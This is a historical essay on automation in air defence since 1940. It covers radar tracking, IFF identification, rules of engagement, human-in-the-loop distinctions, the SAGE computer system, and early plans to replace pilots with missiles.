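# Automation in air defence since 1940 and why people stayed in the loop

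## How an air defence engagement works and where people can sit in it

Air defence means finding and destroying hostile aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. Armed forces have automated this work task by task since the Second World War, and some weapons can do all of it, including firing, without anyone pressing a button. One of them, the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects a ship in the last seconds of a missile's flight, entered service around 1980. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. Most of these systems still have an operator who identifies targets, authorises fire or at least supervises it.

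Armed forces may still keep an operator in air defence because a person catches mistakes that the machine would make alone. Or the machine might do as well by itself, and they keep a person because somebody has to hold the authority to kill and answer for its use. Both arrangements look the same from the outside, because each has somebody at a console. To tell them apart, we need to know in some detail what happens between the first radar echo and the explosion.

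### The engagement chain

An engagement is a chain of steps: detect, track, identify, judge the threat, assign a weapon, authorise, fire and guide, and assess the result. Suppose an unexpected aircraft is flying towards an air base.

A radar picks up an echo. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The first judgement is whether the mark on the screen is an aircraft, since birds, weather and interference can also produce one. A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and supposed identity. The second judgement is whether the latest echo belongs to the same object as the one before. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how American radar aircraft could sometimes follow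 a plane from the moment it left an enemy airfield, which identifies it about as reliably as anything can. But the radar may lose the plane if it passes behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft. When a distinct echo reappears, nothing in it shows where the plane took off.

Identification is harder still. The aircraft may answer a coded radio query. Its radar echo may also reveal the type of engine, because the spinning blades shift the frequency of the reflected signal in a characteristic way. But the engine type doesn't always show whether an aircraft is civilian or military, since the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a doctrine publication of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also allows "procedural" identification, in which commanders set corridors, heights and times for friendly flights. Crews presume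 that an aircraft which keeps to these is friendly, and may presume that one which strays is hostile. They could therefore mistake a damaged friendly bomber for an enemy if it left its corridor to take the shortest route home.

If the crew concludes that the aircraft is an enemy, they still have to judge whether it threatens anything. The radar measures heading and speed but not intent, and an enemy pilot may be leaving or lost. Assigning a weapon is mostly a matter of calculating which launcher can reach the target and when. Computers rank the targets by preset criteria, but someone has to decide how many missiles to hold back for the next raid.

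The next step is permission, which US doctrine splits in two. Commit authority lets a unit prepare, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or by tracking the aircraft with a missile battery. Engagement authority lets it fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as separate even where one headquarters holds both authorities.

After launch, guidance steers the missile, but a person may still be able to stop it. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, notes in the personal account *Patriot Wars* that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. Finally, the radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still flying, and the crew may have to fire again.

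The mistakes cluster in the middle of this chain. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), another chapter of the congressional report, reviewed cases of fratricide, the shooting of one's own or allied forces by mistake. Very few came from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all of them, people deliberately chose the wrong target and the weapon went where they aimed it. This is evidence against assuming that a human in the chain will prevent such mistakes. It does not show that machines would have chosen better, because people made the decisions in nearly all the cases.

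### What a silent transponder means

Identification, friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio query, developed alongside radar, which let crews detect aircraft far beyond the distance at which they could recognise them. In the American Mark XII system, an interrogator mounted with the radar antenna sends a pair of pulses towards the target at 1.03 gigahertz, and the gap between the pulses sets the type of reply requested. A transponder on the aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz. The ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different answers, enough to tell individual aircraft apart. A military mode, Mode 4, encrypts the query so that transponders ignore queries from unauthorised interrogators. Its intended replacement, Mode 5, uses newer encryption for both query and reply, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, an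 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The aircraft may be neutral, its transponder may be broken, or an enemy may be jamming the signals, which Mark XII's military users considered easy to do. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several pilots who flew in the Vietnam War told the congressional researchers that they did this on entering enemy airspace because they feared a query would trigger a reply and give away their position.

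When most aircraft in an area are friendly, many of those that fail to answer an identification query may be friendly too. Suppose that 95 of 100 aircraft are friendly, that one friendly aircraft in twenty fails to answer, and that no enemy ever answers. The radar operator then sees about five silent friends and five silent enemies, so a silent aircraft is as likely to be friendly as hostile. The chance that it is friendly rises as the operator's side gains control of the air, because more of the aircraft flying are its own. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* likewise says that in wars where the United States dominates the sky, failure to answer will probably not justify firing.

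Newer equipment has not ended such losses. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the US and Israeli war with Iran, in apparent friendly fire from Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived. *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a further loss on 4 December, this time to another American aircraft.

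### Rules of engagement

Crews therefore need instructions, set in advance, for dealing with aircraft they cannot identify. Rules of engagement are standing orders on who may fire at what, and under which conditions. Crews can mistake a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend, and *Avoiding Fratricide* explains how the choice of rule depends on which error would do more harm. An aircraft carrier is a single ship of enormous value, and one attacker can disable it, so the US Navy's wartime rule was to presume an approaching aircraft hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least harmless. Forces defending a wide area with several layers of fighters and missiles could presume the opposite, because the next layer would get another chance at an intruder.

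In elementary decision theory, a crew should fire when firing has a lower expected loss than holding fire. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *L* the loss if a hostile aircraft gets through, and *F* the loss from shooting down a friend. Firing has the lower expected loss when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*). If letting a hostile aircraft through is nine times as bad as shooting down a friend, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. The threshold rises to 90% if shooting down a friend is nine times as bad as letting a hostile aircraft through.

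A computer can estimate *p* and apply the threshold faster than any crew. People have to set *L* and *F*, which are not in the radar data, but they can do that in a headquarters weeks beforehand. The rule's reliance on people to set these values therefore does not by itself require a human at the console.

Commanders convey the threshold through a few settings. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

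Crews apply such rules inconsistently. In training exercises, air defence units that had just come under mock attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to. The crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. *Avoiding Fratricide* attributes this to pressure, because a gun crew cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead.

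### How much time there is

Distance and speed set the limit on all this. Suppose that a radar first detects a target at distance *D*, that the target flies straight in at speed *v*, and that the defender's missile, flying at speed *u*, must meet it no closer than distance *K*. The time available between detection and launch is then

(*D* − *K*)/*v* − *K*/*u*.

The values below are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular weapon. In this example, the defending missile averages 1 km per second.

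| Target | First detection | Speed | Closest acceptable intercept | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber at high altitude | 400 km | 0.25 km/s | 20 km | about 25 minutes |
| The same bomber at 100 metres | 54 km | 0.25 km/s | 20 km | about 2 minutes |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km | 1.5 km/s | 15 km | about 40 seconds |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 0.3 km/s | 5 km | about 70 seconds |
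| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 0.8 km/s | 5 km | about 24 seconds |

Flying low delays detection because the curve of the earth hides the missile. A radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 km away, and echoes from the waves can delay detection further. If the defending missiles miss, a gun with a range of 2 km has under seven seconds to stop the slower sea-skimmer and two and a half seconds to stop the faster one. For a ballistic missile, satellites and distant radars can add a few minutes' warning, which helps a crew get ready more than it helps them judge a particular track.

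Defenders have to track and identify every target and assign a weapon to it within these intervals. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one. If four supersonic sea-skimming missiles arrive together, a single operator has six seconds for each. Hawley considers even ordinary ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to approve each step.

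Ballistic missiles leave the least time for a decision, but they can also be the least ambiguous targets, because a true ballistic trajectory does not resemble any aircraft's flight path. This holds only if the system has classified the target correctly. A slow aircraft with a dead transponder is more ambiguous, but it leaves time for a telephone call that might help identify it.

### In, on and out of the loop

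The usual terms for the operator's position are defined by what happens if the operator does nothing. With a person in the loop, the system will not fire until that person approves. With a person on the loop, it will fire unless the person stops it. With people out of the loop, it selects targets and fires with nobody able to intervene. Some weapons, including Patriot, have a switch between settings.

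Cowen and Williams (2021) draw a similar contrast between management by consent and management by exception in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power centre. They favour consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except where there is almost no time. Long uneventful stretches of supervision make operators complacent, and they come to trust the automation over evidence that contradicts it.

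Bode and Watts doubt that the distinction between a required approval and a veto holds when time is short. They argue that if the machine has chosen the target and the operator has seconds to agree, a required approval becomes a veto with a time limit. One of their classifications already counts that kind of approval as on the loop. The formal difference still matters when an operator freezes or a data link fails, because a system that needs approval then holds its fire, while one that only allows a veto shoots. But their objection seems right about how much thinking the operator does.

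A single label for a whole weapon can also mislead, because people may be involved in one step of the chain but not another. Patriot and ships with the Aegis combat system can assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that this saves time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to fratricide, attacks on civilians, or protection for a misidentified enemy. An operator who approves a shot based on an automatic identification is in the loop for firing but not for identifying the target, which is the judgement that matters most.

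### When the pair is a centaur

People often use "centaur", a word borrowed from chess, for any person and machine working on a task together. In the strict sense, the pair has to do better than either would alone. In air defence, the pair easily does better than an unaided person, who cannot intercept a ballistic missile. Doing better than the machine alone is harder, because the operator can add nothing or hesitate over a correct warning until it is too late.

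A person can be in the loop without forming an effective team with the machine. American policy has long required "positive human control" over such systems, but in Hawley's experience developers and users are content to claim it when there is little more than a "warm body" at the console. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

Other people are in the chain because they have the authority to approve an engagement, even if they can't recognise a target better than a radar can. For example, permission to fire the interceptors that protect the US homeland from long-range ballistic missiles originates with the President. Senior commanders may also keep engagement authority to themselves so that a lower headquarters does not accidentally widen a war. If avoiding escalation counts as part of the result, the commander may be improving it.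 Whether a human-machine pair is a centaur therefore depends on how the result is measured, and in air defence the measure has to include at least the attackers stopped and the friendly and civilian aircraft spared.

In any field where machines have taken over skilled work, it is then worth looking for both the date when people stopped improving the result and the date when the organisation removed them. An organisation can keep people for decades after they stop helping, or remove them too soon. Orders and staffing tables record the removal, but finding when people stopped helping requires comparing a person and machine together with the machine alone, and combat seldom provides that comparison. There may also be no single date when people stopped helping in air defence as a whole. An operator could stop helping against sea-skimming missiles long before he or she stops helping against a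 lone aircraft that is twenty minutes away and not answering.

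## 1940 to 1983: plotting rooms, gun directors and the SAGE computers

In the summer of 1940, people did nearly every step of a British air defence engagement by hand. Chain Home radar stations along the coast sent out pulses, and an operator at each station read an echo's distance and direction from a line on a cathode-ray tube. The operator then telephoned the reading to a filter room at RAF Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, north-west of London.

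Several stations usually picked up the same raid, and their readings seldom agreed. Staff called filterers laid the readings out on a map table, decided which belonged to the same raid and settled on a single track. Others checked the track against the known movements of British aircraft. If it matched none of them, tellers phoned it to the operations rooms that controlled the fighters, where plotters pushed counters across another map with long rakes. The plotters changed the colour of the counters every five minutes to match coloured segments on the clock, so a controller watching from above could see how old each position was. The controller then chose a squadron and radioed a heading to the pilots. Chain Home's radars faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps followed the bombers by eye and ear once they had crossed the coast.

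The system did much to win the Battle of Britain, but it was slow and needed a large staff. Its picture could be five minutes out of date. A bomber of 1940 covered about 30 km in that time, and a jet bomber of the 1950s would cover about 80 km. The staff could also mistake a friend for an enemy. On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, the staff, working without computers, took British fighters for a German raid, and the Spitfires that went up to meet it shot down two Hurricanes.

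### Guns that followed the target by themselves

Anti-aircraft gunners had a calculation to do as well as a target to find, because a crew has to aim at the point where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. If the target is at position *P* and flies with velocity *v*, and the shell takes time *T* to reach the aiming point *Q*, then

*Q* = *P* + *vT*.

The aiming point depends on how far the target flies before the shell arrives, but the shell's time of flight depends on the distance to the aiming point. The crew, or an instrument, has to guess the time of flight, work out the aiming point, correct the time and repeat until the two agree. For a target flying at 180 metres per second and a shell that takes ten seconds, the aiming point is 1.8 km ahead of the target.

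In 1940 several people at each battery shared the work of aiming the guns and setting the fuzes. Some kept sights on the aircraft, some matched pointers on the dials of a mechanical predictor, and others turned the gun by hand to follow the predictor's output. A fuze-setter then set each shell to burst after the predicted number of seconds. If the fuze was off by half a second, the target was 90 metres from its predicted position when the shell burst.

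By the summer of 1944 three American devices could do most of this. The SCR-584 radar could track a target automatically once an operator had selected it. Its narrow beam spun slightly off centre, so the echo stayed steady only if the antenna pointed straight at the target. Otherwise the echo grew and faded with each turn of the beam, and the timing of the peak showed which way the antenna had to move. Motors then made the correction, repeatedly, without anyone turning a handwheel.

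The M-9 gun director, an electronic computer from Bell Laboratories, took the radar's measurements, estimated the target's velocity from changes in them and solved the equation continuously. It sent the answer to motors that aimed the guns. The third device was the proximity fuze, a small radio transmitter in the nose of the shell. It set off the explosive when the reflected signal showed that a target was close, so nobody had to predict when the shell should burst. People still searched for targets, chose the echo for the radar to follow, loaded the guns and decided when to open fire.

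This equipment was tested against the V-1, a German pilotless aircraft with a jet engine and a warhead of over a ton. The V-1 suited automatic gunnery very well because it flew at a constant heading, speed and height, as the director's equation assumes. *The Defense of Antwerp Against the V-1 Missile* (1971), a thesis from the US Army's staff college, describes how a compass and gyroscopes held it on course while a small propeller on the nose counted off the distance, until the controls put it into a dive.

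At first, the guns on the hills south-east of London destroyed less than 10% of the V-1s they engaged. Alexander explains why in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. The bombs came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light guns to be effective and too low for crews to swing the mobile heavy guns onto them by hand. Trees and buildings blocked the view, and the gunners had to hold their fire when a fighter chased a V-1 into their area.

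On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, decided to move the guns to the coast. The idea came from Geoffrey Ambler, a reservist on his staff who ran a textile mill in civilian life. Almost 1,000 guns and 23,000 men and women moved. The guns got a strip from 10,000 yards out to sea to 5,000 yards inland, which fighters had to cross above 5,000 feet. The new radars, proximity fuzes and power-driven guns came into wider use over the same weeks. The share of engaged V-1s that the guns destroyed rose week by week from 10% to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74%. The totals for the main offensive show the guns overtaking the fighters.

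| V-1s | 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 15 July to 5 September 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed by the defences | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Shot down by fighters | 924 | 847 |
| Shot down by guns | 261 | 1,198 |
| Brought down by balloons | 55 | 176 |
| Reached London | 1,270 | 1,070 |

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from automation. Alexander cites an estimate that the proximity fuze was seven times as lethal against V-1s as the time fuze it replaced. But the guns had also moved to open ground and no longer shared their airspace with fighters. They moved only once, yet the success rate kept climbing for seven weeks, which fits new equipment arriving gradually and crews getting better at using it.

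The guns did about as well at Antwerp, the Belgian port that the Allies needed for their supplies. More than 2,500 V-1s threatened the city's vital area between October 1944 and March 1945. The defenders, mostly American gun units, destroyed over 70% of these, and 211 landed inside the area. Heavy guns using radar and proximity fuzes accounted for most of the V-1s destroyed.

In both places the defenders had very little identifying to do. The V-1 looked and flew unlike any other aircraft, and at Antwerp the Allies kept close control of their own aircraft nearby. On the English coast, people at a headquarters had largely settled the question of identification before the engagement started, because under their plan no British fighter was supposed to be low over the gun strip. The success of 1944 is therefore good evidence that machines could track, calculate and time a burst better than gun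 crews, but it is little help in judging whether machines could have told a friend from an enemy in a crowded sky.

### Watching screens, and a list of what people were for

As automatic tracking took over tasks, people spent more of their time watching. During the war the RAF wanted to know how long its airborne radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss contacts. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of the job and reported it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped a double step, and the person watching had to press a key.

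Over a two-hour watch, people missed about 16% of the double steps on a dial in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The decline largely disappeared if they rested for half an hour between half-hour spells. A dial in a quiet room is simpler than a radar screen, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The finding is still a problem for anyone who wants a person to supervise an automatic system, because supervising is mostly waiting for something rare.

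In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts made the division of labour between people and machines explicit. A report he edited for the US National Research Council on air navigation and traffic control listed what each did better at the time.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
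| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers have used versions of this list ever since to decide which jobs to automate. It is weak as a permanent guide because machines kept improving. A computer can now store far more over the long term than any operator remembers, for example. Mackworth's results also qualify the first entry, because a person who can detect a faint signal may not go on detecting it for two hours. The list also covers only ability and does not address the authority to fire.

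### Why the US Air Force wanted a computer

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States had very little to stop a bomber carrying one. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public talk by two veterans of the later computer system and a historian, describes one early response, the Ground Observer Corps. At its peak the Corps had 305,000 volunteers, who watched the sky from 8,000 posts and telephoned what they saw to the nearest air base. They reported birds and airliners as Soviet bombers, and the reports took so long to verify that commanders ignored them.

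George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led a committee that expected bombers to approach radars by flying low, under the radar horizon. To catch them, the Air Force would need many stations with overlapping coverage, and plotters with telephones and maps could not have kept up with the reports. Valley learned of Whirlwind, a digital computer that Jay Forrester's group at MIT had begun as the controller for a flight simulator. Unlike most computers of the time, which worked through mathematical problems without having to keep up with outside events, Whirlwind had to respond as events happened, which air defence also required.

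The result was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who helped develop the system, describes a country divided into sectors. Each sector had a direction centre, a concrete blockhouse with a computer on one floor and the crew on another. Equipment at the radar stations turned echoes into digital messages and sent them down ordinary telephone lines at 1,300 pulses per second. The centre stored each message on a magnetic drum with its arrival time, because the computer might take several seconds to process it.

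The computer was IBM's AN/FSQ-7. The installation had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and filled a whole floor. Its main memory held 8,192 words of 32 bits, or 32 kilobytes, and its air defence program ran to 75,000 instructions, about nine times as many as would fit. A short control program therefore fetched one block of instructions and data at a time from the drums, ran it and put the updated data back. Every air defence routine ran at least once a minute, and many ran every few seconds. Each centre had two of these computers. The active one copied changes in the air picture to the other several times a minute, and operators hardly noticed when the two swapped roles.

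Over a hundred Air Force officers and airmen ran the sector from the centre, most of them at consoles two floors above the computer. Each had a 19-inch screen, which the computer refreshed every two and a half seconds with the tracks relevant to that person's job, and a keyboard for sending it instructions. The computer could also force an urgent display onto an operator's screen.

### One bomber through SAGE

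Suppose a Soviet bomber approaches New England around 1960. A radar on the coast, or on a platform or ship further out, automatically picks up the echo and sends it to the direction centre. The computer converts reports from different radars into one set of map coordinates and joins them into a track. Operators in the surveillance section monitor the tracks, a much smaller job than the filterers had in 1940.

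The computer does the first checks on an aircraft's identity, and a person makes the final decision. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a manual for the computer, lists three ways for an aircraft to show that it is harmless. Its transponder can answer the IFF query, it can approach the coast along a set corridor with prearranged code words and manoeuvres, or it can match a flight plan, which all military and commercial flights had to file. The computer continuously compares the plans with the radar tracks, counts how often an aircraft strays from its assigned course and alerts the staff each time. The bomber has no plan on file, so the computer cannot match it to anything, and operators in the identification section then decide that it is hostile.

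People also judged the threat and chose the weapon. When an alarm sounded in the weapons section, the senior director sized up the raid from the computer's display. A weapons director decided to send fighters and handed the interception to an intercept director. At a 1998 panel, an audience member asked whether SAGE could launch a weapon without a person. Earnest answered that it could not, because a launch always took people at two levels, one to designate the target and another to send the missile or aircraft. SAGE therefore kept its operators in the loop, as defined earlier. Edwards, the historian on the panel, added that the designers had contemplated automatic launches.

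In the next step, people chose the attack and the computer did the flying. Odle (2022), in *Serving on a SAGE Combat Crew*, recalls the procedure at the centre in Duluth, Minnesota. An officer decided on the type of attack, the height and the speed and called them out to a technician, who set the switches. The officer then pointed a light gun at the target's symbol on the screen and pulled the trigger. The gun, a pistol-shaped light sensor, detected when the screen drew the symbol under its muzzle, and the computer used that timing to work out which symbol the officer had chosen.

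The computer calculates a course and broadcasts it to the fighter's autopilot, which steers the plane while the pilot searches with the onboard radar. When the pilot has a firm contact, he or she calls "Judy" and takes over the interception. If the pilot has not called by six miles, the officer on the ground orders the pilot to break off and try again from behind. The pilot fires the weapon, and the computer then gives directions back to base.

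In wartime the fighters would have carried nuclear missiles, which had a separate procedure. Two people on each crew had to authenticate the order to use them. The codes were kept in a safe with two combinations, and nobody knew both. This was meant to prevent one person from releasing a nuclear weapon alone, not to improve the identification of bombers.

### The designers' reasons for keeping operators

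Everett and colleagues listed the tasks they thought people still did better. Operators could relay the computer's output by telephone or radio to places without a data link. They could recognise certain patterns "more rapidly and meaningfully than any of our present computers". Most important, they were needed for tactical judgements, such as identifying aircraft and deploying and committing weapons.

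These reasons were unlikely to last equally long. The need for people to relay information was already shrinking, because radio links to autopilots and to the Bomarc missile replaced much of the talking. People's advantage in recognising patterns was, in the paper's own wording, an advantage over the computers of 1957. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on SAGE, forecast in 1960 that partnerships of people and computers would be an interim stage. The case for human judgement was not tied to the computers of a particular year, but the paper gave no experiment to support it. That case also covered both identifying aircraft, which is a measurable skill, and committing weapons, which takes skill in choosing the right fighter but is also an exercise of authority.

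A 1956 internal history in *Some Documents of Historical Interest*, from the System Development Corporation (SDC), notes that replacing the manual system with SAGE increased the need for personnel and demanded more skill from each of them. SDC wrote SAGE's programs and trained its crews, so it had an interest in pointing out how much training they would need. But SDC and SAGE's designers both put the crew at more than a hundred people in each centre, counting only those on air defence jobs.

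### What experiments found about crews, and about doing without them

SDC grew out of experiments at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. In 1951 RAND set up a Systems Research Laboratory in Santa Monica, California, to study how people behave as parts of a large system. The staff included three psychologists, John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman, and Allen Newell, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence. They built a copy of the manual air defence centre at Tacoma, Washington, with mock radar screens, and used IBM machines to prepare imaginary air traffic for the crew to sort out.

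In the first experiment, Casey, 28 college students ran the station from February to June 1952. The laboratory had meant to study how an organisation behaves, but the training seemed to make the students outstandingly good at the job. A military crew followed in early 1953, in Cowboy. They worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the researchers periodically made the problems harder. By the end, according to SDC, they could handle traffic that they could not have handled without the training. Two more experiments with military crews, Cobra and Cogwheel, took place in 1954, mainly to prepare for using the method in the field.

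The Air Force then adopted the method across the country. It combined realistic simulation, training the whole team together, and telling the team straight afterwards how it had done. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, published by Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and Biel in 1959, concludes more generally that complex systems perform as intended only if their designers and managers leave room for flexibility, and that the way to get it is to harness people's ability to learn. That ability is a better argument for a human crew than a fixed list of abilities, since no program of the 1950s could reorganise its own work after performing badly.

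The evidence behind it has limits. No comparison group practised without the feedback, so some of the improvement might have come from practice alone. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper on the same experiments, describes psychologists who had to intervene constantly to keep the simulation going, so they were not detached observers. The crews were also running a manual centre, so their improvement shows that people could learn the job, but not whether a computer might have done it better.

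A group at the University of Illinois came closer to testing whether an operator still improves the result. Its system, Cornfield, was a simulated air defence in which a computer could evaluate threats, choose interceptors and steer them to their targets. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) reports that a trial in 1958, the year the first SAGE centre opened, had compared different degrees of human intervention. This was the comparison needed to answer the question for the steps Cornfield covered. The system generally did very well whether people intervened or not.

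Sinaiko and Shpiner then ran the defence without people and varied the attack. The computer defended a small central area against 22, 29 or 37 targets, using three to six interceptors. With three interceptors, it destroyed 68% of the targets in the lightest attack and 57% in the heaviest. With six, it destroyed 91% and 85%, and no targets reached the defended area. Keeping one interceptor in reserve over the centre helped most when there were few interceptors. A tougher attack, with all 60 targets heading for the centre in three waves, overwhelmed the six interceptors, and about 20 targets got through in an average run.

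These results are impressive for 1960, but the simulation left out what made the real job difficult. Every target gave a strong signal with no background noise. The computer counted a target as destroyed once an interceptor came within five miles. It did not have to tell enemy aircraft from airliners or from friendly bombers with broken transponders. Cornfield is therefore evidence against one reason SAGE's designers had given, that people were better at assigning weapons, but it did not test their other reason, that people were better at identification.

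### Jamming and the Sky Shield exercises

The Soviet Union never attacked, so the defences have to be judged by exercises. In three exercises called Sky Shield, held between 1960 and 1962, the United States and Canada grounded civilian aircraft and sent their own bombers against the defences. The results suggested that the defences would have intercepted only about a quarter of the bombers, and in a real attack the rest, carrying nuclear weapons, would have caused a catastrophe.

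People who had built SAGE were not surprised. Les Earnest, who joined the project in the 1950s with some experience of electronic warfare, asked a radar specialist in his first week what happened if the enemy jammed the radars, and was told that they shut down. Earnest judged that SAGE could not track bombers that jammed actively and dropped chaff, strips of foil that produce false echoes. Edwards added that many of the tests had been fudged. The centres were also easy targets, because the Air Force had put them above ground and many stood on bomber bases that an enemy would attack first.

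Odle remembers a better result. In one exercise at Duluth, against B-52s that jammed both radar and radio, his side reportedly stopped 99% of the attackers, although he had "no idea" how well he had done himself. Jamming was a regular part of training by then, and the centre had a room for electronic warfare. But the 99% figure is weak evidence, because it is a single reported score from people grading their own side, and I would not set it against Sky Shield.

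None of these exercises compared crews with an automatic system, but they do show that jamming and low flying defeated detection and tracking, the steps that SAGE had automated most completely. An identification operator could add little if the computer had no track to show, and the filterers who had once pieced tracks together from conflicting reports were gone by then.

### Which jobs outlived SAGE

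SAGE began to shrink before it was finished, according to Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019). The Air Force planned 46 direction centres in 1955 but built 22. It had shut five of them by 1963, and only six were left from the end of the 1960s. Backup stations with newer transistor computers, originally meant to take over if missiles destroyed the main centres, took on part of the work. There were 12 of these stations by 1972. The last vacuum-tube machines ran until 1983.

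The SAGE centres closed mainly because the threat changed. The Soviet Union had invested in missiles, which SAGE could neither stop nor survive, and the expected fleets of bombers never appeared. Volmar argues that the programme owed less to a rational match of problem and solution than its historians have assumed. Most of the consoles were shut down because their centres closed, so no one had to show that a computer could replace the consoles' operators. The weapons room at Duluth had scopes for twenty controllers in four teams, but a peacetime crew had only four or five controllers, who could each expect about one training flight per shift.

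Those numbers fell steeply while the division of work between operator and computer stayed much the same, so a reader could easily mistake the drop for the point at which people stopped being useful.

In 1983 the Joint Surveillance System replaced SAGE, with smaller computers in a few regional centres and radars that the Air Force shared with civilian air traffic control. By then telephone data links and automatic tracking had replaced the filterers, tellers and plotters of 1940, and the proximity fuze had replaced the fuze-setters. The jobs of maintaining thousands of vacuum tubes had begun and ended with SAGE. People still decided what an unknown aircraft was and sent fighters after it. Odle had done that work without a computer at a manual radar station in Alaska, where he guided fighters by voice to real Soviet aircraft, which he had never had to do at Duluth.

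On 11 September 2001, the regional centre at Rome, New York, still had surveillance staff, identification technicians and weapons controllers on duty. The hijackers of American Airlines Flight 11 had switched off its transponder, so the technicians searched their screens for an unlabelled echo and telephoned civilian controllers to ask where the aircraft was. They had not found it when it struck the World Trade Center.

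## 1957 to 1976: plans to take people out of air and missile defence

Under SAGE, a pilot still flew the fighter and officers at consoles chose its targets. Before the first SAGE centre opened in 1958, the British government had announced that missiles would gradually replace fighters, and the US Air Force was testing an unmanned interceptor that SAGE would steer. Both plans would have removed pilots but kept the people on the ground who decided whether an aircraft was hostile. Engineers gave a computer control of most of the battle only in defence against ballistic missiles.

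### Britain's forecast of 1957

Duncan Sandys, Britain's Minister of Defence, published the government white paper *Defence: Outline of Future Policy* in April 1957. He told Parliament that missiles would "increasingly" replace fighters, but that the change would take "a good number of years" and manned aircraft would keep a wide variety of roles. The speech is quoted in Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through*, an essay by a historian. Sandys was more careful than the white paper's reputation suggests, which is that it declared the manned fighter finished.

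The reasoning started from the hydrogen bomb. A 1955 government study had estimated that ten of them could cause 12 million civilian casualties in Britain. If 100 bombers came with one bomb each, fighters that shot down 90 would still let ten through, and no fighter could stop a ballistic missile. Sandys concluded that the country should spend its money on deterring an attack. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, had also asked for £100 million in savings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain's New Defense Policy* (1957), the British cared even more about saving manpower than money.

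The Royal Aeronautical Society traces the policy to a working party that expected nuclear missiles, pilotless supersonic aircraft and bombers flying at up to 70,000 feet. These arguments concern speed, height and cost, and do not imply that a missile system would be better than a pilot at telling a bomber from an airliner.

The government cancelled several advanced fighters but spared the English Electric P.1, which became the Lightning and served until 1988. The government had also meant to abolish Fighter Command but kept it. According to Hansard (1957), the record of Parliament, the government already expected in May 1957 that fighters and anti-aircraft missiles would complement each other "for many years". They still do, and the RAF still flies piloted fighters.

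Sandys was right that missiles would become a major part of air defence, but the Soviet Union went on flying bombers. In peacetime, the RAF still needed pilots to fly alongside Soviet aircraft that came near British airspace, identify them and escort them away, because the crew of a missile battery could only fire or wait.

### BOMARC, the interceptor without a pilot

The American pilotless interceptor was BOMARC, a winged missile about 12 metres long. A rocket launched it, and two ramjets then took it to more than twice the speed of sound. SAGE sent it steering commands until it was near the target, when its own radar seeker took over. The Air Force had planned a choice of nuclear or conventional warheads, but engineers struggled to build a seeker accurate enough for a conventional one, and in November 1956 the Air Force settled on nuclear warheads only.

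The people in the SAGE centre still identified the target and ordered the launch.

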